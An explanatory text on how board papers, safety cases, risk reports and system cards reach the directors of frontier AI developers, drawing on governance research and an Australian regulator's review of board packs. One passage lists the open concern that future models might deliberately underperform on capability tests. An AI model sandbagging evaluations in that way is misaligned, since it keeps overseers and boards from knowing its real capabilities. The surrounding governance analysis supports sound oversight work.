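# Board papers and safety cases in the governance of AI risk

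## What boards do and which documents reach them

Board papers are the documents that a company's directors read before they meet to oversee management and make the company's largest decisions. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, based on evidence, by a system's makers that it is safe enough to use in a stated context. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases, and a number of researchers, governments and companies now want them for AI. Both kinds of document matter at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their directors may have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and they will rely mostly on what management gives them to read.

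### The board and its committees

A board of directors is the small group responsible for a company as a whole. It sets strategy, appoints the chief executive and oversees how managers run the business. Executive directors are senior managers, such as the chief executive or the finance director, who also sit on the board. Non-executive directors have no management job at the company. They serve part-time, often alongside posts elsewhere, to question the executives and hold them to account. Both kinds of director have the same legal duties in Britain, where the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) maintains the governance code for listed companies. According to the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), an executive director's duties cover the whole business, so a finance director must also speak up on matters outside finance. American companies tend to call non-executives outside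 directors, and the chief executive is often the only manager on the board.

The chair leads the board and sets its agenda. A company secretary supports the chair, looks after procedure and keeps information moving between managers and directors.

A committee is a smaller group of directors to which the board delegates part of its work. Its written terms of reference set out its responsibilities and authority. Listed British companies normally have committees for audit, pay and nominations, and some add one for risk, which can relieve an audit committee that is short of time. A committee can spend an afternoon on test results that the full board has only half an hour to discuss. It reports to the board after each meeting, and its minutes normally go to every director. The board keeps final responsibility and still has to endorse the material decisions in the areas it has delegated.

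A full board meets only a few times a year, and between meetings the executives hold nearly all the facts. The FRC makes the chief executive responsible for ensuring that management gives the board accurate, timely and clear information. This is awkward because the managers whose work the directors must judge also choose most of what the directors see. The board can be poorly informed even when managers act in good faith. Mondaq's *A Guide To Better Board Reporting* (2018) points out that executives often have plenty of data but cannot always foresee what the board wants, so they send too much or too little. Directors cannot always correct an omission by asking, because they may not know that the missing information exists.

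Directors can also visit sites, talk with staff, and take independent professional advice at the company's expense. The FRC expects the audit committee to meet the auditors without management at least once a year, and the chief executive to tell the board about disagreements among senior managers before a final decision. These channels help directors test a paper but seldom replace it. Peter Allanson, a consultant at Britain's Good Governance Institute, explains in *Writing board papers* (2026) that directors have a legal duty to inform themselves about what they decide, and that they cannot meet it without the relevant material.

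### The life of a board pack

The board pack is the full set of papers that directors receive before a board or committee meeting. To see how one comes about, suppose that the board of a frontier AI developer will meet on a Thursday in June, and that one item on the agenda is the release of a new model. (Companies differ on whether such a decision belongs to the board at all, a matter for a later section.)

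Planning for the item starts months earlier, with a forward agenda that assigns subjects to the year's meetings. The chair and the company secretary draw it up with the rest of the board and review it before each meeting in case something new has come up. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), guidance from the Chartered Governance Institute and Board Intelligence, a firm that sells board-reporting tools, describes this process. It advises bringing a large subject to the board over several meetings, so that directors do not first encounter it on the day they must approve it. This advice suits the release of a model well. Important news that arises between meetings should go to the board at the earliest opportunity.

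Next, someone has to tell the author what to write. The company secretary does this together with the paper's executive sponsor, the senior manager who answers for its content. Here the sponsor might be the head of safety and the author a researcher who has never sat in a boardroom. A proper brief covers:

- why the board wants the paper, and what directors have already seen on the subject
- which questions the paper should answer
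- what the directors will have to do once they have read it.

The author then drafts the paper. Pantelides finds that most delays arise at this stage, partly because authors wait for more recent data. A team still testing a model has an obvious reason to wait too.

The sponsor reviews the draft, and sometimes a management body or board committee must also approve it before it goes to the board. The company secretary checks whether an outsider could follow it and whether it contradicts other papers in the pack. Some company secretaries can send a weak paper back to its author, whatever the author's rank, while others only collect the papers they receive. Late drafts leave less time for this review, which is the last chance to catch an error before the paper reaches the board.

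Pantelides recommends sending the pack out at least five working days ahead, usually through a secure website, since it may hold some of the company's most sensitive information. For the June meeting, that means the Thursday before. The author must finish before then, so the directors will discuss test results that are more than a week old, unless someone brings an update to the meeting.

At the meeting itself the directors should already know the paper. Allanson sees no need for a detailed presentation unless the sponsor wants to stress a point or has new information. Directors put their questions, and the chair sees to it that the debate is not cut short. The board can then approve the release, refuse it, choose another of the options or ask for further work. Many company secretaries like the chair to sum up the outcome aloud before moving on, according to ICSA's *Minute taking* (2017),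 because directors can then correct the summary on the spot. (ICSA is the former name of the Chartered Governance Institute.)

The company secretary drafts the minutes, and the chair and the other directors confirm their accuracy. ICSA says minutes should include at least the key points of discussion, the decisions, the reasons for them where appropriate, and the agreed actions, including any authority the board has delegated. British law requires companies to keep board minutes for at least ten years, and courts treat them as evidence of what happened unless someone proves otherwise. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's *What are minutes and why do we need them?* (2024) advises secretaries to record what the board did rather than what people said, with enough context to explain the decision. For a significant decision, the FRC suggests also recording the issues that directors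 raised. In the example, a minute that reads only "the board approved the release" would not show later readers which risks the directors had weighed. The pack fills part of that gap because the papers stay on file with the minutes.

### Papers for decision, discussion and information

The papers in a board pack serve different purposes. Management writes a short decision paper when it needs the board to choose, approve or refuse something, and a discussion paper when it wants directors' views on an open question that does not yet need a ruling. An information paper, which some companies mark "to note" or "for assurance", updates directors or gives them evidence that a process is working, and requires no decision.

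The same subject can come to the board in all of these forms. The developer's managers might bring a discussion paper early in the year on how much risk the company should accept from its next model, a decision paper in June on the model's release, and an information paper in the autumn on what the company has learned from monitoring the model in use.

If a paper on a new model is labelled "to note", the decision stays with management, and a director who objects has to reopen it. Managers can also ask for a decision so late that the board can do little except agree. The FRC's risk factors for poor decisions include a habit of bringing matters to the board for sign-off instead of debate. It therefore wants each paper to state what is expected of directors, and Pantelides would put this on the first page.

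### The documents that describe AI risk

AI developers also produce safety documents that did not begin as board papers. Four of them come up repeatedly in the rest of this subject and are easy to confuse.

| Document | Question | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How does the company assess and reduce severe risks from all its models? | The developer's management and safety staff | Staff who apply it, the board, regulators, the public |
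| Safety case | Is this system safe enough in this context of use? | The developer's staff, sometimes a dedicated team | Independent reviewers, then whoever decides: senior managers, the board or a regulator |
| Risk report | How much risk do the company's models pose at present, given its safeguards? | The developer's staff | The board, outside reviewers, the public |
| System card | What did tests of this model find, and which safeguards does it have? | The staff who built and tested the model | Customers, researchers, the public |

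A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. Typically, the developer names dangerous capabilities, such as providing substantial help with making a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards that a model beyond the threshold would need. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

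A safety case concerns a single system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that it is an argument about outcomes, so test results alone are not enough, and neither is proof that staff followed the company's framework. Suppose the framework requires no extra safeguards for models that score below a certain line on biology tests. In the safety case, staff must show that the new model falls below the line and explain why a model below it is safe enough. The burden of proof is on them because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. (A later section examines a safety case in detail.) Boards should not yet expect finished safety cases, however. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute concede in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) that nobody yet knows how to write a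 full and correct one for a frontier system.

A risk report is a developer's periodic overall assessment of its models' risks and its safeguards. Anthropic uses its reports to explain how its models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and whether in its view the benefits justify the risks. It publishes them with some passages redacted. METR, an outside evaluator, read Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* and gave its own assessment of one section in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

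A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, capabilities and safeguards. Much of its evidence may also appear in a safety case, but the developer does not have to use the system card to argue that the model is safe enough.

Any of these documents can end up in a board pack, attached to a decision paper or as an item to note. Whether a document belongs there depends on its decision usefulness, meaning how much it helps the reader make a better decision. For example, a system card may be entirely accurate without helping a director decide how to vote.

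### Why AI risk strains this arrangement

Few non-executive directors can check a claim about an AI model's capabilities the way a retailer's directors can check a sales forecast against last year's accounts. Buhl, Sett and colleagues observe that AI expertise is concentrated in the frontier companies, that developers learn about their systems before anyone else, and that some of what their staff know is hard to convey even when they are obliged to share it. They are writing about regulators, but there is a similar gap in knowledge between a developer's researchers and its part-time directors. This gap makes the board more dependent on management's papers and less able to find fault with them.

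Experts are unsure too, and Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list among the open problems how far anyone can rely on tests of a model's capabilities, whether testers are finding everything a model can do, and whether future models might deliberately underperform. Developers also cannot measure some of the relevant quantities directly. Purely as an illustration, Buhl, Sett and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A few weeks of tests could not measure the frequency of something so rare. The developer has to infer it from indirect evidence, such as a model's failure at tasks an attacker would need to complete, so directors have to judge a chain of reasoning instead of a measured number.

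Most of the harm may fall on people outside the company. British directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders while having regard to others, and an ordinary board paper on risk reflects these priorities in its sections on revenue, legal exposure and reputation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues exclude those items from their definition of risk to society. They define catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which could far exceed anything the company stands to lose. A board paper could therefore cover every risk to the business and still omit the largest risk, unless someone asks the author to treat harm to outsiders separately.

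Finally, AI models and the policies governing them can change faster than boards meet. A model can gain abilities after its release as users find better ways to prompt it and as developers connect it to other software or train it further. The illustrative safety case by Buhl, Sett and colleagues includes a margin for a year of such improvements, and once they use up that margin, the developer must write a new case. Anthropic had five successive versions of its safety framework in force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, a period in which a board that meets quarterly would have met once or twice. Reports also lag behind events. The risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted, so a director who read it for a meeting in mid-September would have had information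 that was two months old.

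## How directors use information and where packs fail them

Researchers have studied how directors use the information that managers give them and why managers sometimes hold it back. Surveys and a large regulatory review cover the board packs. The evidence comes from banks, insurers, state-owned firms and listed companies, so it applies to frontier AI developers only by analogy.

### What board minutes show

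Boards meet in private, so researchers usually infer what directors do from public facts, such as how many come from outside the company, or interview directors, who may exaggerate their contribution. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) used board minutes instead in *What do boards really do?* Eleven Israeli companies in which the government holds a large stake gave them complete minutes for one year between 2007 and 2009, including what each person said.

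The method appears in an earlier working paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011). Schwartz-Ziv went through 4,758 pages of minutes from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, and coded 2,459 items by hand. For each item she recorded whether the board took a decision or only received an update, whether management offered more than one option, whether the directors asked for more information, and whether they followed the chief executive's proposal.

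The boards mostly listened and agreed:

- They received 1,422 updates and made 1,037 decisions.
- About two-thirds of the items concerned supervision, such as approving accounts or contracts. Only 1% concerned strategy.
- Management presented a single option 99% of the time.
- Directors went against the chief executive's proposal, wholly or in part, in 2.5% of cases.
- They asked for further information or a later update on 8% of the items, and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%.

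These percentages make the boards look more passive than they were. A meeting covers many items, and in 63% of meetings the directors asked for more, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Directors also drop some objections before the vote. At two of the companies, directors thought the proposed annual budget far too large. One board told its chief executive to write a smaller one. At the other, the chief executive replied that interfering with his budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved it unchanged, so a count of votes would show no disagreement.

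The figure on single options matters most to anyone who writes a decision paper. A director who sees one proposal can accept it, reject it or ask for more work, and rejecting it may leave the company without a plan. Some of the Israeli directors asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say which it preferred. One board that had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions refused for months and told the disputing parties to agree on one. At another company, which had lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive picked a new one and told the directors in an update. The board voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

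The study has limits. Minutes do not capture what directors and managers say to each other outside the room. Government ministers appoint the directors of these companies. The directors earned only $185 to $350 a meeting and their reappointment did not depend on results, so they may have had less reason to push managers than directors elsewhere. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach respond by citing interview studies of large American companies, whose directors also avoided confronting the chief executive. One person did all the coding, and although she reviewed it at least twice, a second coder might have classified some items differently.

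### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

The boards in the minutes could only react to what managers told them. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) model mathematically when a chief executive will tell the board what he knows. If he shares his information, the directors can advise him better, but they can also monitor him more closely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chief executive values good advice on a project at 10 and being overruled at −40. If he tells a friendly board everything, he expects it to overrule him one time in ten. That is an average loss of 4, which is less than the advice is worth, so he tells it. He expects a strict board to overrule him half the time, for an average loss of 20, so he keeps quiet. The strict board then has less information than the friendly one. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can be better off with a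 board that is friendly to management.

In a later theoretical paper, *Biased Boards*, Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016) find that this conclusion depends on how much more the chief executive initially knows than the board, and on whether the board can commit in advance to how it will deal with him. If his information advantage is large and the board cannot commit, the best board is neutral or leans towards him, but if the board can commit, the best board leans against him.

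Both papers derive what a self-interested chief executive would do under stated assumptions, and neither studies a real one, but the Israeli minutes contain a case that fits. A young chief executive was good at launching projects and raising money for them but poor at day-to-day management. He regularly reported a set of operating indicators to the board until they deteriorated so badly that he stopped. The directors took many months to agree that he was wrong for the job. Some of them told him so, and he found a post elsewhere.

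The same incentive could affect how managers at an AI developer report a safety team's doubts to the board. Suppose the head of safety suspects that the tests of a new model missed a dangerous ability. The board might know an outside expert who could settle the question, but it might also delay the release. If managers expect only the delay, they have a reason to describe the doubt as a technical detail and leave it out of the pack. Replacing the directors with stricter ones would not solve this, and might make it worse, unless the board could also get the information without relying on managers to volunteer it.

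### When outside directors help

If information matters this much, outside directors should do more good at companies where they can learn the facts easily. This is hard to test by comparing companies, because a board's make-up and the company's results affect each other. For example, a company in trouble may appoint more outsiders, who would then look like the cause of the trouble.

In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) avoided this problem by studying a change in American law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, meaning directors without a job at the company or a significant business tie to it. New stock exchange rules then required a majority of independent directors on the whole board. Many companies already complied, but the others had to add outsiders regardless of their results.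 On average, outsiders' share of board seats rose from around 60% in the late 1990s to 71% in 2005.

The reasoning behind the test starts with C, the cost to an outsider of becoming well informed about the company. Let V<sub>out</sub>(C) be the company's value when outsiders control the board, and V<sub>in</sub>(C) its value when insiders do. Both fall as C rises, but V<sub>out</sub> falls faster because outsiders have more to learn. Adding outsiders raises the company's value when C is below some critical cost C*, because the benefit of their independence outweighs the harm from their ignorance, and lowers it when C is above C*.

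The researchers could not observe C directly, so they estimated it using data on stock market analysts. They assumed that a company was hard to understand if few analysts followed it, or if the analysts' profit forecasts were far off or disagreed widely. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas's 2007 draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005 and gives the size of the effects. The table shows the changes associated with an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies differ) in the share of outside directors.

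| Companies | Return on assets | Market value relative to the book value of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for outsiders to understand | up 1.6 percentage points | up 11% |
| Hard for outsiders to understand | down 2.2 percentage points | down 17.8% |

Across all companies, the effects cancelled out. The published version of 2010 shows the same pattern, which may explain why earlier studies struggled to find that independent directors made any difference. In the law review article *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, Tung (2011) suggests that the studies may also have struggled because many directors who count as independent have too much in common with the chief executive. He cites research by Hwang and Kim on large American companies from 1996 to 2005, which found that directors monitored the chief executive less well when the two shared a background, such as military service or a home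 region. Eleven of the fourteen directors at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud, were formally independent.

Frontier AI developers are probably among the companies that are hard to understand, at least on safety. A clear board paper should make it easier for directors to become informed. But Duchin and colleagues measured how well analysts could predict profits, not what directors read, so their study is only indirect evidence for the value of good papers.

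### How much there is to read

The most common complaint about board packs is that they are too long. In a 2017 survey by ICSA and Board Intelligence, 74% of governance professionals, who help to assemble the packs, thought their own were longer than necessary (ICSA, 2017). This rose to 85% at organisations with a turnover above £500 million, where packs averaged more than 250 pages a meeting, or over 2,000 pages a year for the main board alone. ICSA did not give the number of respondents in its announcement. The Chartered Governance Institute (formerly ICSA) later updated the survey with answers from 1,857 people at 1,676 organisations, and put the average pack at 220 pages in 2025.

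The Society for Corporate Governance, an American professional body, published a report with Board Intelligence in 2026. Half of the organisations in the report had heard from directors in the past two years that their materials were too long, and 43% that they were too detailed, according to Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026). Their directors can each receive from 300 to more than 500 pages within a short period, including committee papers.

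Board Intelligence helped design these surveys, which ask about length and focus, and it sells tools for writing shorter board papers, so it gains when companies believe theirs are too long. The respondents also selected themselves. People who are unhappy with their packs have more reason to respond, so the true share of dissatisfied organisations is probably lower than 74%. The large sample of 1,857 does not correct this bias. The American figure may also overstate dissatisfaction, because a complaint from a single director in two years might be enough for an organisation to count. Page counts depend less on opinion and are probably more reliable. The surveys establish that the complaint is common, but they cannot show that long packs lead to bad decisions.

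A stronger source is the 2019 *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report* by ASIC, Australia's companies regulator. ASIC began the review after a public inquiry exposed widespread misconduct in the country's financial industry. It chose seven large firms, including the four biggest banks, and used its legal powers to make them hand over documents. It received more than 29,000, including agendas, papers and minutes, and held 60 interviews with directors and executives. ASIC had no reporting product to sell, but its sample was small and came from an industry already in trouble.

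ASIC examined the packs for board risk committees and gives average lengths for six companies: 137, 171, 197, 251, 299 and 703 pages. The overall average is 293, but it falls to 211 without the highest figure. That is close to the Chartered Governance Institute's 220, although the two sources cover different kinds of meeting.

At two to three minutes a page, a 220-page pack takes about 7 to 11 hours to read. The same calculation gives the following reading times for other packs.

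| Pack | Pages | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Average board pack in 2025 (Chartered Governance Institute) | 220 | 7 to 11 hours |
| Average risk committee pack (ASIC) | 293 | 10 to 15 hours |
| Longest risk committee packs, company average (ASIC) | 703 | 23 to 35 hours |
| Board and all committees at one company (ASIC) | 900 | 30 to 45 hours |

Reading for one average risk committee meeting therefore takes about ten hours or more, at least as long as the least busy committee in the review sat in a whole year. Many directors serve on several boards, and companies often hold committee and board meetings on consecutive days, so the packs arrive together. The estimate also assumes a reading speed that suits ordinary business prose. A retired banker reading for the first time about tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen will need longer.

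Directors who have ten hours of reading and perhaps four hours to do it in will read the summary and the items they already know to be difficult, and skim the rest. They can therefore miss information they need if the author put it in the parts they skim.

### Why packs grow

A board paper's author risks more by leaving something out than by putting too much in. If a problem comes to light later, an author who mentioned it, even on page 180, can show that the paper disclosed it. ASIC suspected something similar, writing that the packs were so dense that it could not tell whether they existed mainly to inform directors or to spare the writers from judging what to omit.

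Nobody else has much reason to shorten the papers, either. Many of the Australian companies had templates and guidance on length, but their papers often exceeded both. ASIC took this as a sign that chairs were not paying enough attention to what they received. Directors' complaints do not always reach the writers. The American survey found that 88% of organisations ask directors about meeting materials in the annual evaluation of the board, but only 11% have a formal way of collecting their views at other times, so a writer may repeat a mistake for a year before hearing about it.

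This kind of length shows when the same subject appears in several papers with slightly different figures, and when papers exceed the company's own limits. One Australian chair's directors had just received 900 pages for a round of board and committee meetings. The chair thought 130 pages could have explained the issues, which would have taken the directors four to six and a half hours to read instead of 30 to 45.

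### Detail about the past and about the company itself

In the 2017 survey, 68% of respondents said their packs were too operational, covering the daily running of the organisation at the expense of strategy. The figure was 86% at organisations with a turnover below £10 million. Managers spend their days on operations, and the easiest way for them to write a board paper is to adapt a report they have already written for other managers. Small organisations may have nobody with the time to do more.

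An operational paper lists activities, which in AI safety might include the number of tests the team ran, the people it hired and the tools it bought. The list can be accurate and still leave directors unsure whether the model is safe enough to release. They tend to ask about the activities, because the paper contains nothing else to ask about, and the board meeting becomes a second management meeting.

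ICSA also found that 59% of respondents thought their packs did not look far enough ahead. Past events are easier to report because the figures already exist. At the Australian firms, most measures of non-financial risk (the risk of breaking the law, mistreating customers or failures of people or systems) counted breaches of the law that had already happened. A few firms also tried leading indicators, which tend to change before harm occurs, such as the number of problems that internal auditors reopened after managers had declared them solved. ASIC thought these attempts were useful but too crude to show reliably when a firm was approaching its limits.

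Fixed agendas make the problem worse. Standard items, mostly set at the start of the year, filled the risk committees' meetings. The committees that met about monthly discussed a wider range of new matters than those that met less often. In the American survey, more than half of organisations set the agenda at least four weeks before the meeting. An AI developer could learn in those four weeks that users have found a way around a model's safeguards, and a paper written to the original agenda would not mention it. In a backward-looking paper, all the figures describe periods before the last meeting and none indicates what will happen if the trend continues. Directors learn less about a new model from a count of past incidents than from knowing that its test scores have risen with each version and are now close to the threshold for extra safeguards.

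ICSA described packs as too internally focused, though it gave no percentage for this. Most of a company's data come from its own systems, and managers find it safer to report on things they control. A reader can check where a paper's evidence comes from. If every number comes from inside the company, the paper probably has little about competitors, customers, regulators or the public. At an AI developer, an inward-looking paper might describe the company's safeguards in detail but omit what attackers have already done with other developers' models, or what the company's own model would add to the danger.

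### Results without implications

Some packs contain the right facts but don't explain what they mean. Directors told ASIC that their papers were so dense that they struggled to see which matters were important, and many needed to talk to managers to get the context. ASIC took this as a sign that the papers were inadequate. At two of the firms, some board members could not explain the measures their board used to track compliance, or understood them differently from one another. At another firm, the chief risk officer doubted that one measure was accurate and suggested that the firm would drop it. The chair of the risk committee, interviewed separately, defended the measure and gave no hint of a plan to drop it.

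Expert authors often omit the implications because they seem obvious. Others omit them because they are unsure what the implications are, and feel safer giving only a number than making a judgement that might be wrong. This uncertainty is probably a common reason in papers on AI risk, since experts disagree about what test results show.

Suppose a paper reports that a model scored 62% on a biology test. A director needs to know how human experts score, whether the test resembles anything an attacker would have to do, and what the company would do differently at 72%. If the paper includes none of this, the number cannot help anyone decide. The easiest way to spot this problem is to stop after each result and ask what follows from it. Another sign is that the presenter's spoken explanation at the meeting is more useful than the paper.

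The measures in a pack may also fail to cover what directors need to know. One Australian firm said it would accept no deliberate, material or notable systemic breaches of the law. It had a measure for material breaches but none for deliberate or systemic ones, so its directors could not know whether it was meeting its own standard.

### Buried bad news

At some firms, the directors had received the warning but would have had to search for it. One chief risk officer's report always used the same headings in the same order and dealt mainly with risks rated green (within limits) before it came to those over or about to reach their limits. Other reports put important information in appendices, or referred to further papers without making clear how they fitted together. Committees received an average of 10 to 43 separate papers per meeting, depending on the firm, and a director could read them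 all without noticing that three described parts of the same problem.

When an author fills in a standing template, the worst news can end up wherever the template puts it, without anybody intending this. Managers also have reasons to prefer good news, particularly before a large audience. By 2019, six of the seven firms routinely had all their non-executive directors at risk committee meetings, up from one in 2016. Some of ASIC's interviewees thought this would make the reporting rosier, and one remarked that "the better the audience, the better the news".

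A reader can check for buried news by comparing the appendices with the summary. If an appendix contains something that would change the reader's mind and the summary omits it, the author has buried it, whether on purpose or not. The reader can also check how the risks are ordered. One of the better compliance reports listed them from most to least severe. The committee's chair said that earlier reports had also contained the key information, but it had stayed hidden until the board made a deliberate effort to change the reports.

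Other important information never appears in a paper. Six of the seven firms held closed sessions of the risk committee, in which non-executive directors met without managers or with only the chief risk officer present. Directors valued these sessions because they could discuss sensitive matters freely. Two of the six firms kept minutes, two kept minutes of some sessions or parts of sessions, and two kept none. The minutes that existed did not show whether anything important had come up. An absent director had to rely on somebody else's account, and whoever wrote the next paper might never learn what had worried the committee.

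### Whether a shorter pack is better

The reading times are a strong reason to shorten packs. ASIC nevertheless declined to recommend a page limit, arguing that the problem is unnecessary length rather than length itself.

Suppose a pack of 220 pages contains one page with a serious warning, and a director has time to read 80 pages. If she picks them at random, her chance of seeing the warning is 80 in 220, or 36%. If someone cuts the pack to 30 pages and she reads them all, she will see the warning only if it survived the cut. The short pack is therefore better for her only if the chance of that is above 36%. Real directors do not read at random, and a good summary would improve the odds for the long pack. But the benefit of cutting still depends on who does it and how they choose. A careful editor with no stake in the matter would keep the warning nearly every time, while a manager whose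 bonus depends on the project might remove it.

Some short reports have left out the warning. The Israeli chief executive who stopped reporting bad indicators shortened his board's papers by removing information that would have helped the directors. One Australian firm included its measures of financial risk in the chief risk officer's headline report, which was meant to highlight what mattered most, but put the measures of non-financial risk in a separate report by the compliance officer. A director who read only the headline report would have missed the measures for the kind of risk that was causing the industry the most trouble. Another firm's parent board had never set its own limits for compliance risk. It received whatever management thought relevant and had no standard for judging whether something was missing.

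Headline risk reports at the seven firms averaged from 4 to 42 pages, but ASIC did not report that firms with shorter ones managed their risks better. Readers cannot check this from the published figures, because ASIC gave the firms new letters in each chart to hide their identities. They cannot tell, for example, whether the firm with the 703-page packs had one of the worst records on risk. In their surveys, ICSA and the Society for Corporate Governance asked people about their packs but did not test what directors had understood or how well they had decided.

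An omission is also harder to detect than excess length. A director can see that a pack has 700 pages and complain to the chair, but cannot tell from a 30-page pack alone that it omits the results of a failed test. AI developers therefore have to keep the source documents for a safety paper available to directors, and someone other than the paper's author needs to check it against them.

### When directors know and do not act

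Better papers will not help much if directors accept bad news too easily. Boards of large financial firms set a risk appetite, which is the amount of risk they will let the company take in pursuit of its aims. Managers are supposed to stay within it and report to the board when they do not.

ASIC found that firms had operated outside their appetite for non-financial risk for months or years. At one firm, all three categories of financial risk stayed within appetite for 24 months, while two of the three categories of non-financial risk were outside it the whole time and the third was close to the limit. At a second firm, 62% of measures of non-financial risk were outside appetite or approaching the limit in September 2018, compared with 6% of measures of financial risk. One non-financial risk there had been outside appetite for 30 months in a row. The regulator concluded that boards had in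 effect accepted more risk than they had officially approved.

The stated limits were partly to blame. Two of the firms declared that they complied with all laws or required full compliance. A large bank will always break some rule, so it will always exceed a limit of zero breaches. Directors soon stop worrying about a report that is red at every meeting, and they can no longer tell an ordinary month from a dangerous one. An AI developer could create the same problem by promising that its models will never help with a harmful request. No developer can keep that promise, and its board would learn more from a limit that the company normally meets.

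Directors also tended to express concern without taking further action. At one board meeting, managers made three separate requests for approval of things they had already done without permission. The minutes record that the board expressed concern each time and approved all three. In the risk committees' minutes for 2018, ASIC found signs of active oversight in 29% of the items that needed a decision and 32% of the others. It counted questions and requests for more information as well as rejections. The minutes were brief and may have left out some challenges, so the true figures could be higher.

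Many of the firms acknowledged that they had long been outside their risk appetite and expected to need more time to return to it. Several blamed a shortage of people with the right expertise. One said it would change how it provided some products and services if it expected to remain outside its appetite for long.

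## Settling who decides and on which document

At a single meeting, one Australian board in ASIC's review approved three things its managers had already done without permission. This can easily happen if nobody has settled beforehand which decisions belong to the directors. Anyone writing a safety paper at an AI developer needs to know what the company is about to decide and who will decide it, because that determines whether to write a decision paper or an information paper.

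### Naming the decision

A developer makes several decisions about a model over its life. They rest on different evidence, and some are much harder to undo than others.

| Decision | Evidence available | How easily the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue training | Results from earlier models, tests of partly trained versions | It can stop at any time but loses the money already spent |
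| Deploy internally | Tests of a finished or nearly finished model | It can switch the model off, but may already rely on code the model wrote |
| Release | Tests of the model and of its safeguards | It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded |
| Accept a residual risk (what remains after safeguards) | An estimate of the remaining risk | It can add safeguards later, though harm may come first |
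| Pause | Signs that a model or safeguard is not working as expected | It can resume at any time, but rivals may have moved ahead |

Internal deployment is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. A company may let a new model write code or help train its successor long before selling it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a risk report to cover any model the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

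Managers can also ask a board to accept a residual risk without drawing attention to it. Suppose a paper recommends releasing a model in June and mentions on page nine that one of the model's safeguards will not be ready until August. Directors who vote for the release also accept two months without that safeguard, perhaps without noticing.

The company has to decide who can start a pause and who can end it. An engineer who sees a model behaving dangerously should not have to wait for a board meeting to stop it. Restarting is less urgent, and managers will by then be under pressure to make up lost time, so it is better to involve the directors in that decision.

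If the board has to approve a decision, managers can't act on it until the directors vote. If managers only consult the directors first or inform them afterwards, management still decides. Managers may also not tell the board at all. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in 2022, said on *The TED AI Show* (2024) that the board had learned of the release from Twitter.

Telling the board about a decision afterwards does little harm if the company can still undo it. This is an argument for reserving the board's vote for serious residual risks and for steps the company cannot take back, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. A board that voted on every test and update would slow the company down and would often not understand what it was approving. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that managers who expect a veto may also tell the directors less.

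### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic has published its procedure for risk reports:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too, and the drafters may revise the report in response.
3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about developing and deploying the models.
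4. They promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses most of the directors.
5. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

Ordinarily, the directors hear about the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But they receive the internal comments along with the report, which most boards would not. A director who reads that an employee thought a test was too easy can ask about it at the next meeting, whereas the report alone might not have revealed the disagreement.

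Marginal risk is the risk that a developer's model adds to the risk other developers' models already pose. Suppose, with invented figures, that managers put the yearly chance of a catastrophe involving their new model at 1 in 100,000 and consider this acceptable. In that case, the board has no vote. Now suppose they put it at 10 in 10,000, but argue that rivals' models would create a risk of 9 in 10,000 anyway, so their own adds only 1 in 10,000. Because this argument relies on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve it. Anthropic must then also explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

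The directors' right to vote therefore depends on the managers' estimate. If the managers are too optimistic about the absolute risk, they will see no need for a marginal argument, and the directors who might have corrected them will not get a vote. Other parts of the policy reduce this danger. Anthropic commits to acknowledging a significant absolute risk even where its contribution is small, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could object to an estimate they think is too optimistic.

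Anthropic's policy has no specific rule on who judges whether marginal risk plays a "major role", but the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy. The officer may therefore decide whether anyone else gets a vote on a report that the officer and the chief executive would otherwise approve together. By contrast, a report counts as significantly redacted, which can lead to a compulsory outside review, if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust thinks it is. Applying the same rule to marginal risk would let the directors claim a vote for themselves.

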